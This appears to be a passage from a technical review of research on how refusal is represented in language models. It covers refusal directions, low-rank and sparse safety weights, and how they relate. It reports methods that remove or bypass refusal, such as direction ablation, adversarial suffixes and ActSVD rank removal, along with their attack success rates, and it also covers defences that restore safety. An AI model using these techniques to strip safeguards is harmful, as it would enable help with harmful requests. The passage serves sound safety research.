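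The directions may be less distinct than they could be, because the search used example answers that the researchers had generated with the difference-in-means direction, so all the directions aimed at the same change in behaviour. A search over thousands of adjustable numbers might also find a vector that disrupts refusal even though the model never normally uses it. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised an adversarial suffix to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffix produced harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. So text can affect this direction, although an optimised suffix is not ordinary text. Wollschläger and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Pan and colleagues (2025), who studied how safety fine-tuning shifts activations and identified several independent refusal directions.

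### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a request is incomplete, requires an ability the model lacks, or assumes the model is human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 difference-in-means directions from different types of non-compliance, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a stream this wide would have a cosine of around 0.01 or 0.02, so a cosine of 0.5 means the directions differ but have a lot in common. The safety-related directions were closer to each other than to those for missing abilities or missing information.

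When Joad and colleagues added the directions, nearly all of them made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. They compare this to a single control knob. Their main results support the comparison only weakly, because they use strengths at which most of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, which leaves little room for differences. Even so, the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen-7B refusing about half of the prompts, the same as before. The directions also changed the wording of the refusals in different ways. For example, the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't.

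Removing directions separated the types more clearly. Without the safety direction, the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the types unrelated to safety. Yet removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types stopped 70% to 87% of refusals on a common test set. Geometry helps explain this. If 11 directions of equal length all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, their average has a cosine of about 0.74 with each of them, so removing the average takes out more of each direction than removing any one of the other ten would.

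On the same test set, the main safety direction stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals. This is puzzling because Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction eliminated most safety-related refusals, and Arditi and colleagues found a strong effect in Llama-3 8B, a model that both groups tested. Whether a direction works seems to depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large stock. Some features recurred across many types of refusal, others in only one or a few. A shared core with specialised additions would explain why the directions have a common effect but produce differently worded refusals. It also means that the number of refusal directions depends on how many kinds of non-compliance one counts as refusal.

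### Repeated opening words in the training data

Refusals of many different requests lie nearly along one direction, which Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces partly to how refusals begin. The study uses OLMo-2-1B, an open model whose developers also released its intermediate training stages. For each of 60 harmful prompts, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from the prompt's activation and put the result in one row of a matrix. The average of the rows is the difference-in-means direction, and the matrix's stable rank is lower when the rows line up more closely. The stable rank was only about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60.

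During training on a refusal, the error on the first word pushes the last-layer activation in the direction

```
push  =  w_r  −  Σ p(t) · w_t
```

Here w_t is the vector the model uses to score token t, p(t) is the probability it currently gives that token, and r is the refusal's first token. If every refusal starts with "I", every push contains the same vector w_r, so the pushes tend to point in similar directions. Labunets proves that the matrix recording the first word of each training refusal has a stable rank of one divided by the share of the most common word. If 60 of 80 refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 80/60, or about 1.3. If 16 first words are equally common, it is 16. The proof doesn't cover the middle layers, where researchers usually take refusal directions, so those layers need experiments.

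In the main experiment, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. To compare the copies fairly, Labunets took each from the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the time. Copies with more varied openings had a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers, and removing a single direction reduced their refusals less. Labunets found a similar but weaker pattern in the original model when comparing groups of harmful prompts whose refusals began in more or less varied ways.

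This suggests that refusal is low-dimensional partly because the training data is repetitive, and that this could change if developers wrote refusals differently. But the evidence comes from one small model that had already learned to refuse before the fine-tuning. Labunets also didn't test removing several directions at once. Varied openings may make refusal harder to remove, or may only require an attacker to remove more directions.

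### Comparing a model with its base version

Another way to measure the dimension of refusal is to compare a chat model with its base version. Researchers run both on the same prompts, subtract one set of activations from the other, and count the independent directions in the difference. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that this method is misleading when the chat model receives each prompt inside its usual chat template and the base model receives plain text, because the difference then includes the effect of the formatting.

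Nakamura counted the components needed to capture 95% of the variation in the difference. Using the same template for both versions reduced the count from about 46 to 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 34 to 17 in Gemma-2-9B and from 34 to 16 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The correction doesn't affect the directions Arditi and colleagues found, because they compared harmful and harmless prompts within one model and used the same template for both.

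Even the corrected counts need careful reading, because much of the difference is a single average shift that all prompts share. After Nakamura subtracted this shift, the remaining variation needed 76 to 80 components. Labunets also kept the average in when computing the stable ranks in OLMo, and a large average shift pulls the stable rank towards 1 even when individual prompts vary around it in many ways.

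The shared shift appears on harmless prompts too, so it is not the refusal direction either. Even with matching templates, the cosine between the main component and the refusal direction was only 0.18 to 0.39. Nakamura then subtracted the average shift on harmless prompts, which raised the cosine to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma. Part of this agreement follows from the arithmetic, because after the subtraction the average difference is the chat model's difference-in-means vector minus the base model's. That difference will resemble the refusal direction unless the base model already has a similar vector.

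Nakamura also tested whether the components mattered by taking the three largest found in the comparison with matching templates and removing them in a band of middle layers. Refusal fell from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama, while removing three random directions left it at 94% or more. Eliminating refusal took the removal of one component in Gemma, at least 20 in Qwen, and 20 over a wider band of layers in Llama. Removing the second-largest component in Llama had almost no effect, so a component's size is a poor guide to its importance. Ordinary contrasts, such as English versus French, also gave low component counts, only about two to three times as high as those for safety.

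### Models that reason before answering

All these experiments used models that start answering right after the prompt. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, and whether it refuses might be determined at any point in that chain. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models. For each prompt, they generated several chains of thought and several answers from each chain. In all four models, answers to the same prompt varied less when they came from the same chain, so whether the model refuses is at least partly determined after the prompt ends.

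The first sentence of the chain of thought could determine whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused. Given a request about identity theft, the model refused every time it began its reasoning by noting that someone was asking for this, and nearly always complied when it began by trying to work out how someone might do it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each model, one from the end of the prompt and one from the chain of thought. They compared requests that the model refused with requests that it answered, drawing both from collections of harmful and borderline prompts. This contrast is closer to refusal itself than a comparison of harmful and harmless requests. The table shows how often the models refused 487 new prompts:

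| Model | Intact | Prompt direction removed | Chain-of-thought direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The effect was less reliable on 24 requests that all four models normally refused. On a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance, average scores after removal ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and direction. Removal also damaged these models more than it damages ordinary chat models. Removing the chain-of-thought direction typically lowered scores on difficult reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value. In GPT-OSS-20B, removing the prompt direction raised the share of unfinished chains of thought on the 24 requests from 2.4% to 40%.

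Removing either direction reduced refusal in every model, but the two directions generally had low cosine similarity. In reasoning models, then, the direction researchers find also depends on whether they look before or during the reasoning.

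## Where do low-rank parts of weight matrices fit in?

Wei and colleagues also searched the same Llama-2 models for parts of weight matrices, rather than single entries, and concluded that about 2.5% of what they call "ranks" are critical for safety. This result concerns weights, but the method finds them through directions in activations, so the result is easy to confuse with the refusal direction. For example, *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) cites Wei and colleagues' result together with that of Arditi and colleagues as evidence that low-rank structures govern safety. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the refusal direction in terms of rank-1 matrices in weight space, although it comes from activations.

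### Finding the main output directions of a matrix

The method, ActSVD, uses harmful requests paired with refusals, as the scores for single weights did. Wei and colleagues ran the model on 128 such pairs. For a weight matrix W, they collected W's input at every token of the refusals. These inputs are the columns of a matrix X, so WX contains the corresponding outputs.

Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of factorising a matrix, then finds the direction along which these outputs are largest overall. Next it finds the perpendicular direction along which the remainder is largest, and so on. If the columns of U are the top r directions, the matrix

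```
Ŵ  =  U Uᵀ W
```

is a version of W that can output only along those directions. Of all matrices with rank r or less, it reproduces the outputs WX with the smallest squared error.

Ranking directions by W's outputs can give a different answer from ranking them by W alone. Suppose W triples the first coordinate of its input and leaves the second unchanged. Going by the weights alone, the first axis ranks higher. But suppose that during refusals the input's first coordinate is always 1 or −1 and its second is 10 or −10, in all combinations. The outputs are then ±3 along the first axis and ±10 along the second, so ActSVD ranks the second axis higher.

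For each direction u, the matrix uuᵀW is the part of W whose output lies along u. Wei and colleagues call these rank-1 parts "ranks". They usually contain no zeros, so removing one changes almost every entry of W.

### Separating safety from general ability

Removing only the top safety rank from each matrix lowered the 7B model's average accuracy from 0.58 to 0.38, about the level of guessing. As with single weights, the ranks that matter most for refusals also seem to be needed for writing any text.

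Wei and colleagues therefore ran ActSVD again on ordinary instructions and answers. Let Πˢ be the projection onto a matrix's top safety directions and Πᵘ the projection onto its top utility directions. They subtracted from W the matrix

```
ΔW  =  (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W
```

Read from right to left, this expression takes the output of W, keeps the part in the safety directions, and then discards any component of that part in the utility directions.

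The edit never changes an output's component along the utility direction, but it can add a component outside that direction, even to an output that had none. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the utility direction is (1, 0) and the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8). The edit turns an output of (6, 8), which lies entirely along the safety direction, into (6, 0). It turns an output of (5, 0), which lies entirely along the utility direction, into (5, −2.4). It takes experiments to find out whether the added component harms general ability.

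In the 7B model it did little harm. The table shows four of the best settings that Wei and colleagues report, with directions counted per matrix:

| Model | Safety directions targeted | Utility directions protected | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, adversarial suffix | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 96 of 4,096 | 646 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6 of 4,096 | 96 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
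| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 120 of 5,120 | 1,520 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 120 of 5,120 | 720 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The 2.5% figure corresponds to the limit of about 100 directions that Wei and colleagues set for the 7B model, but six directions, or 0.15%, worked just as well. At an accuracy of 0.58, removing directions made the model comply with 71% of plain requests, compared with 6% when they removed single weight entries. The result was weaker for the 13B model, which kept refusing most plain requests unless the edit also lowered its accuracy to 0.52.

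"Six directions" means six in each weight matrix. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each, which makes 224 matrices and up to 1,344 directions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that six directions carry safety in the model as a whole.

### Output spaces and the residual stream

Those 1,344 directions don't all lie in the same space, because the seven matrices in a layer produce different kinds of output:

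| Matrix | Takes its input from | Its output is |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Residual stream | Vectors that attention compares to decide which tokens to use |
| Value | Residual stream | Information that attention can carry to other tokens |
| Attention output | Combined values | An addition to the residual stream |
| Gate and up | Residual stream | Numbers that determine how active each MLP unit is |
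| Down | Activity of the MLP units | An addition to the residual stream |

Only the attention output matrix and the down matrix write to the residual stream, so only their ActSVD directions are directly comparable with a refusal direction. A cosine between a query direction and the refusal direction would be meaningless, even though both have 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B. The residual stream and the matrices that read from or write to it can be rotated together without changing the model's behaviour. This rotation would turn the refusal direction but not the query outputs, so the cosine would change.

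Value directions are a partial exception, because multiplying one by the attention output matrix gives the direction it produces in the stream. The outputs of the gate and up matrices pass through a nonlinear step before they reach the stream, so their directions have no fixed equivalent there.

For the matrices that do write to the stream, the two approaches lead to very similar edits. Arditi and colleagues show that removing the refusal direction r̂ from all activations is equivalent to a permanent change in the weights. Every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that turns tokens into vectors, becomes

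```
W′  =  W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W
```

Any constant terms that a layer adds to the stream need the same change. Removing one ActSVD rank without the utility correction gives W − uuᵀW, which has the same form. This shared form explains why Perin and colleagues could describe the refusal direction using rank-1 matrices.

But r̂ is the same vector in every matrix, whereas ActSVD computes a new u for each one. If the 64 attention output and down matrices of Llama-2-7B are placed side by side as one wide matrix, removing r̂ changes it by a matrix of rank 1. Removing one ActSVD rank from each of the 64 could change it by a matrix of rank 64, if all the directions differ. ActSVD also edits the matrices that don't write to the stream, and these seem to matter. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) repeated the procedure on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that editing all the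 MLP matrices weakened refusal clearly more than editing the down matrices alone.

A refusal direction is usually computed from the end of the prompt, whereas ActSVD uses the tokens of the refusal itself, so ActSVD's directions may reflect how the model words a refusal as well as what makes it refuse.

### The low-rank part of what training changed

Another low-rank object comes from comparing a model's weights before and after safety training. Perin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on between 22,500 and 65,600 pairs of answers ranked by preference. They then subtracted the old weights from the new ones and applied SVD to the difference:

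```
D  =  W_after − W_before  =  s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …
```

In each term, v is a direction in the matrix's input, u is a direction in its output, and s is the strength of the connection between them. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. Perin and colleagues define the safety subspace as the span of the first k output directions u. Unlike ActSVD, this calculation uses no prompts, so it measures how much the weights changed but not how much that affects refusals.

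To choose k, Perin and colleagues added only the part of D inside this subspace to the original model and looked for the smallest k that brought the attack success rate within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. That k was 6 for the Llama model with the most training data and 3 for the others, including two versions of Mistral-7B. This procedure tests whether the subspace is sufficient, whereas removing ActSVD ranks tests whether those ranks are necessary. But the paper reports only attack success for the partly updated models, so some of those models may have written nonsense.

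A few directions were enough to reproduce one effect of the training, but the change as a whole was far from low-rank. In the Llama model with the most data, the top 10 output directions accounted on average for 39% of the size of D (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and the top 100 for 61%.

Perin and colleagues used this subspace to study why further training weakens safety. After they fine-tuned the Llama models on mathematics problems, the top 10 directions accounted for a smaller share of the total change from the original weights. The share fell from 0.39 to 0.22 in the model trained on the most safety data and from 0.43 to 0.17 in the model trained on the least, which also lost more of its safety. They think fine-tuning counteracts the safety directions. But the share would also fall if fine-tuning left those directions alone and made large changes elsewhere.

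Their intervention gives better evidence. Before fine-tuning, they strengthened the low-rank part of D by adding it again, multiplied by a factor α:

```
W_LoX  =  W_after + α U Uᵀ D
```

With k = 6 and α = 1.25, attack success was 7% instead of 52% after fine-tuning on a harmless set of instructions, and 9% instead of 63% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Strengthening all of D worked less well and made the model incoherent at lower values of α, which supports the idea that the top directions matter most for safety.

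The method didn't always help. In the Llama model with the least safety data, it raised attack success from 69% to 81% after fine-tuning on ten examples designed to make the model absolutely obedient. Before any fine-tuning, it also lowered the helpfulness of the model with the most safety data from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale.

### Combining the constructions

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safe model on 500 harmful answers and reversed the resulting weight change to estimate what makes the model safe. They then used a variant of ActSVD to find each matrix's main output directions during refusals, and kept only the part of the reversed change that lay along those directions.

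Adding this part to a Llama-3.1-8B model that had lost its safety while learning to classify news raised its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 4% to 100%, while its classification accuracy fell only from 86% to 85%. An earlier method that adds an unfiltered safety change reached 51% refusal and 69% accuracy. The useful part of the change therefore seems to lie largely within the directions prominent during refusals. In a separate test, safety improved gradually as Zhou and colleagues kept more directions, so the subspace has no clear boundary.

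A weight change also has an input side, which both LoX and ActSVD leave out when they define a subspace. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) estimates an input subspace and an output subspace from the difference between a chat model and its base version, then corrects later fine-tuning by shrinking the parts of an update that lie outside either one. Each subspace keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the sum of squares. In Perin and colleagues' Llama models, a threshold like that would include roughly half of the 4,096 directions or more, so a "safety subspace" can have three dimensions or thousands, depending on the definition.

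### When low rank is a setting

Some weight changes are low-rank because the training method limits their rank. LoRA trains two small matrices whose product is the weight change, and the researcher sets the maximum rank by choosing their size. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA produces changes with exactly as many non-negligible singular values as the chosen rank. Because that rank was chosen beforehand, the result doesn't show how many directions safety needs. A more informative test is to lower the permitted rank until training fails.

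Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, did this with reasoning models that had become less safe. In a 14B model, a rank-1 change to each MLP matrix made the model about as safe as training all the weights did, with less damage to its reasoning. When they trained all the weights, the changes in most layers had a stable rank of about 40 to 100, so ordinary training didn't find the low-rank solution. In a small instruction-following model, LoRA didn't give a good balance between safety and usefulness.

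The best single place for the rank-1 changes was the up matrix, whose output isn't in the residual stream. Changing only the down matrix, which does write to the stream, worked noticeably worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that a single refusal direction may explain why rank 1 suffices. If so, the change to the up matrix would have to respond to a direction already in the stream. The success of a rank-1 update is therefore not evidence that the update writes the refusal direction.

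The table compares the objects that these studies call small:

| Object | Where it lives | What "small" means | Intervention that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety weight set | Chosen entries, rows or units of the weight matrices | A small share of the model's weights | Set the weights to zero or return them to earlier values |
| Refusal direction or subspace | The residual stream, which all layers share | Few dimensions compared with the width of the stream | Remove it from activations or add it to them |
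| Safety ranks from ActSVD | The output space of each matrix separately | Few output directions per matrix | Subtract the corresponding part of each matrix |
| Top directions of a training change | The output space of each matrix separately, sometimes also its input space | Few directions per matrix reproduce the effect of the whole change | Add only that part of the change to the earlier model |

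## Does either claim imply the other?

In general, neither claim implies the other, though in special cases one does. A small set of weights can change activations in thousands of directions, and a single direction can depend on billions of weights. The argument is mostly arithmetic, illustrated with a few experiments.

### Few entries can have high rank

An attention output matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The table shows five ways to change such a matrix. In the fourth, u and v are lists of 4,096 non-zero numbers.

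| Change | Entries changed | Share of the matrix | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 1 | 0.000006% | 1 |
| One whole row | 4,096 | 0.024% | 1 |
| The diagonal | 4,096 | 0.024% | 4,096 |
| Every entry, by uᵢvⱼ | 16,777,216 | 100% | 1 |
| Every entry, by a random amount | 16,777,216 | 100% | 4,096 |

Changing one row affects only one output value, while changing the diagonal, which has the same number of entries, affects all 4,096 independently. The rank of a change can't exceed the number of rows or the number of columns it touches. *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (2024) uses this in a fine-tuning method that trains only 1% to 2% of a model's weights. One version includes the diagonal among those weights so that a very small update can still have high rank.

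The stable rank of a change depends on where its nonzero entries are as well as how many there are. Suppose a change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 123 nonzero entries in every row and column, or 3% of the matrix, all of size a. Its largest singular value is at most 123a, and its squared entries add up to 4,096 × 123a². Dividing this sum by the square of the largest singular value gives a stable rank of at least 4,096/123, or about 33. If the positions and signs were random, the stable rank would be about 1,000.

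Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a general form of this trade-off. They define one number that is small for low-rank matrices whose directions are spread over all the axes, and another that is small for sparse matrices whose entries are spread over all the rows and columns. The product of the two numbers is at least 1, so no matrix can have both properties to a high degree.

### Sparse changes of nearly full rank in trained models

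Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, often changes few weights but changes them in nearly every direction. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after such training. They count training on preferences between answers as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. In Tulu 8B, the figure was 81.4%, yet the average rank of a matrix's change was 99.8% of the maximum. They point out that these updates span almost the whole space using a small share of the weights, unlike a low-rank update, which would stay within a subspace.

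Some of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, 2026). *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found, in a model with 30 billion weights, that the sparsity appeared mainly when the training program converted its more precise copy of the weights to bfloat16. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) accounted for this rounding and still found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for ordinary supervised training.

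Rounding can even turn a dense change of rank 1 into a sparse change of higher rank. Suppose training adds 0.001 to every entry of a small matrix:

```
weights:  0.1   1       stored change:  0.001   0
          1     0.1                     0       0.001
```

In this number format, adding about 0.001 changes a weight of 0.1 but not a weight of 1. Rounding halves the number of nonzero entries in the change and raises its rank from 1 to 2.

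A nearly full rank is therefore weak evidence that many directions matter. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took the change that reinforcement learning had made to each matrix and kept only its strongest rank-1 part, scaled up to the strength of the whole change. Adding this part to the original model gave it about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance. Supervised training did not show this pattern. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports something similar in robot-control models, where the top few directions carried most of the improvement even though low-precision training had filled the other directions with noise. So a change can be sparse and have nearly full rank while one direction per matrix produces most of the effect. However, these experiments measured reasoning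 and robot control, not refusal.

### From a set of weights to a direction

The sparse-weights claim can be true when the low-rank claim is false. Suppose a model distinguishes 1,000 kinds of harmful request and signals the i-th kind by writing a 1 on the i-th axis of its residual stream. Another 1,000 weight entries, one for each kind, turn these signals into refusals that each begin with a different word.

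Setting those 1,000 entries to zero stops every refusal. Removing one direction from the activations doesn't. The average of the signals points along (1, 1, …, 1), but removing that direction lowers each signal only from 1 to 0.999. Removing any k-dimensional subspace takes away, on average, at most k/1,000 of a signal's squared length, which is 0.5% for k = 5. (Subtracting the fixed vector (1, 1, …, 1) from every activation would suppress all the signals, but it would also disturb whatever harmless prompts keep on those axes.)

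Now suppose that every refusal begins with the same word. The model scores this word by adding up the 1,000 coordinates, and removing the direction (1, 1, …, 1) makes the sum zero. One direction now controls every refusal, although the number of weights is still 1,000. Only the wording of the refusals has changed, which fits Labunets' finding that removing a single direction worked less well on models with more varied refusals.

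In a real model, Wei and colleagues select entries row by row, and 3% of a row is about 123 of its 4,096 entries. If the selected positions are more or less independent from row to row, the removed part of the matrix will have full rank. The removed part could be a rank-1 edit along a direction with no zero coordinates only if the selected entries formed whole columns.

To some extent, the scoring formulas favour the same columns in every row, because the input factor in a Wanda score is the same for all rows and the gradient in a SNIP score also contains the input. If a few inputs were much larger than the rest, the selected weights in many rows would be in the same columns. If every row's selected weights were in the same 123 columns, the rank could be no higher than 123. Excluding the weights that matter for general ability probably reduces this overlap, because weights on an input that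 is always large will score highly on ordinary text too. Only measuring the rank could show how strong the effect is.

Each MLP unit can only add multiples of its own write vector to the residual stream, so n units can directly shift the stream in at most n dimensions. If a researcher could stop refusal by switching off 20 units, subtracting what those units write would have the same effect, and the low-rank claim would hold with k no larger than 20. For sets this small, the sparse-weights claim therefore implies the low-rank claim, but it does not imply that k = 1.

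The limit is useless for the 20,000 units that Chen and colleagues selected, because the stream in their Llama-2 model has only 4,096 dimensions. The units' write vectors could span all of these dimensions or lie along one line. Chen and colleagues ranked units by how much their activity changed during safety training, which favours neither possibility.

The subspace that a small set of units writes to also needn't contain the refusal direction. Suppose that an early unit writes a harm signal h, perpendicular to the refusal direction r̂, and that a later unit has the activity

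```
m  =  max(0, amount of h − 0.5)
```

and writes r̂. When the amount of h is 1, m is 0.5 and the model refuses. If an experimenter halves the early unit's output, m falls to 0 and the refusal disappears. The early unit controls refusal completely, although its write vector has a cosine of 0 with r̂. Both claims are then true, but about different steps of the process.

There is some evidence that real models work in steps like these. *From Detection to Refusal* compares pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as instructions for making a bomb and for making a model, and identifies, without using a refusal direction, attention heads that attend more to the harmful word. Switching off up to 5% of heads, starting with the highest-scoring, reduced how much certain later heads wrote along the refusal direction. *Tripwire* (2026) conjectures that safety neurons become active on harmful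 input and that their sustained activity triggers the later computation that produces the refusal. If refusal depends on earlier steps that detect harm, an attribution method could select many weights involved in those steps, and their write vectors might look unrelated to refusal.

A weight change can also have a low-dimensional effect because its inputs are low-dimensional. Suppose the change D adds 1 to each diagonal entry of a weight matrix, so D is sparse and has full rank. If the inputs x from harmful prompts are all multiples of (1, 1, …, 1), the shifts Dx all lie along that direction. Observing this one-dimensional effect in the activations would not reveal the rank or sparsity of D.

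Labunets proves a bound for less extreme cases. Let the rows of a matrix A be the inputs from different prompts, and let B be an invertible matrix whose largest singular value is κ times its smallest. Then

```
stable rank(A) / κ²   ≤   stable rank(AB)   ≤   κ² × stable rank(A)
```

If κ = 2, inputs with a stable rank of 1.3 give outputs with a stable rank of at most 5.2, no matter how many entries of B are zero. Labunets applies the bound to training gradients passed back from the last layer to earlier ones, and treats it as an idealisation because a real layer does not apply the same matrix to every prompt. The bound is also loose when κ is large. But it shows how repetitive training data could produce a low-dimensional refusal signal in a model whose weights are not sparse.

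### From a direction to a set of weights

The low-rank claim can also be true when no small set of weights is responsible for safety. Suppose all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix equal 1/4,096, and harmful prompts supply the input (1, 1, …, 1). The output is then also (1, 1, …, 1), which is the model's signal to refuse. Removing this one direction from the activations deletes the signal. But all the entries contribute equally, so however an experimenter ranks them, setting the top 3% to zero leaves 97% of the signal along that direction.

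The result is different if the experimenter can change weights to new values instead of only deleting them. Subtracting 1/123 from every entry in 123 of the columns also changes 3% of the matrix. The new output is the average of all 4,096 inputs minus the average of the 123 chosen ones, which is exactly zero for the harmful input. For other inputs, the edit adds only a small error if the 123 inputs are a fair sample. So even when one edit is dense, a sparse edit may have the same effect.

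Someone who knows the refusal direction may be able to construct a sparse edit easily. In principle, they could rewrite a single MLP unit so that it responds to the refusal direction and writes its opposite. In Llama-2-7B, this would change about 12,000 of the 6.7 billion weights. But those weights may have had nothing to do with safety before the edit. If any alteration counts, the sparse-weights claim follows almost automatically from the low-rank claim and is very little evidence of where safety was. The sparse-weights claim is informative only for interventions that add no new mechanism, such as setting weights to zero or restoring their earlier values.

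Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, provide a real example of a dense edit built from a direction. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection, computes a difference-in-means direction ŝ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. It then changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

```
W′  =  W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ
```

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. The change to each matrix has rank 1, but it alters every entry where the corresponding components of ŝ and w̄ are both nonzero, unless rounding erases the change. In a model like Llama-2-7B, the attention output and down-projection matrices alone contain about 2 billion weights, close to 30% of the model.

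The method made most of the tested models safer. Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while its compliance with harmless requests fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. Attacks from one jailbreak collection succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 90.7% of the time before the edit and 36.7% after. Compliance with harmless requests fell further in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 98.6% to 91.4%.

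Abu Shairah and colleagues also applied the method to the Dolphin models, whose developers had trained them not to refuse. To find a usable direction, they had to add a system prompt with an instruction to refuse harmful requests. They then edited the weights and removed the prompt. In a Dolphin model with 3 billion weights, the edit raised refusals from 50% to 86%. When they computed the direction without the prompt, the edit instead lowered refusals from 50% to 33.6%.

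These results show that a direction is enough to construct an effective weight edit, but not that safety was spread over those 2 billion weights beforehand or that the edit had to be dense. The dot product of w̄ with an input is the average of the numbers in the matrix's output, so the edit pushes towards refusal when that average is positive and away from it when negative. Abu Shairah and colleagues intended a small, consistent push, and a sparser edit might provide one just as well.

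### Rotating the residual stream

How many weight entries an edit changes also depends on the axes of the residual stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove what Elhage and colleagues had observed, that a rotation of these axes need not change the model's output. Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and make these replacements throughout the model:

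```
residual stream:                 x        becomes   Qx
matrices that read from it:      W_read   becomes   W_read Qᵀ
matrices that write to it:       W_write  becomes   Q W_write
```

A reading matrix now computes W_read QᵀQx, which equals W_read x, the same result as before. The writing matrices, including the one that turns tokens into vectors, produce outputs rotated to match the stream. The matrix that scores the next word reads from the stream, so it also undoes the rotation.

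The theorem requires that the normalisation step between layers gives the same result whether it comes before or after the rotation. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides x by a measure of its length, and a rotation doesn't change length. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, so these scales first have to be merged into the matrices that come next. Some other models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others. Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move this subtraction into the preceding matrices.

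After this preparation, a rotation preserves the rank and singular values of every weight change, but it can greatly change the number of nonzero entries. For example, if a change to a writing matrix has a single nonzero entry of 64, a suitable rotation turns it into a full column of 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1. The squares still add up to 4,096, and the rank is still 1.

A rotation can also make a dense edit sparse. Arditi and colleagues' permanent removal of the refusal direction changes nearly all the entries of the writing matrices, which is about 2 billion weights in Llama-2-7B. If the model is first rotated so that the refusal direction becomes the first axis, the same edit only sets the first row of each of those matrices to zero. That changes about half a million weights, or less than 0.01% of the model. The rotated model behaves identically to the original if neither is edited or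 if both are. A refusal direction therefore always gives a sparse safety weight set in some coordinates, but probably not in the ones the developer released.

Pruning researchers already use this freedom. In *DenoiseRotator*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) train rotations that concentrate importance scores, including Wanda's, on fewer entries before pruning. When they removed two of every four weights from Llama-3 70B with a standard method, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 8.1 points. When they rotated first, it rose by only 3.4. So the number of entries a model can do without depends partly on the coordinates.

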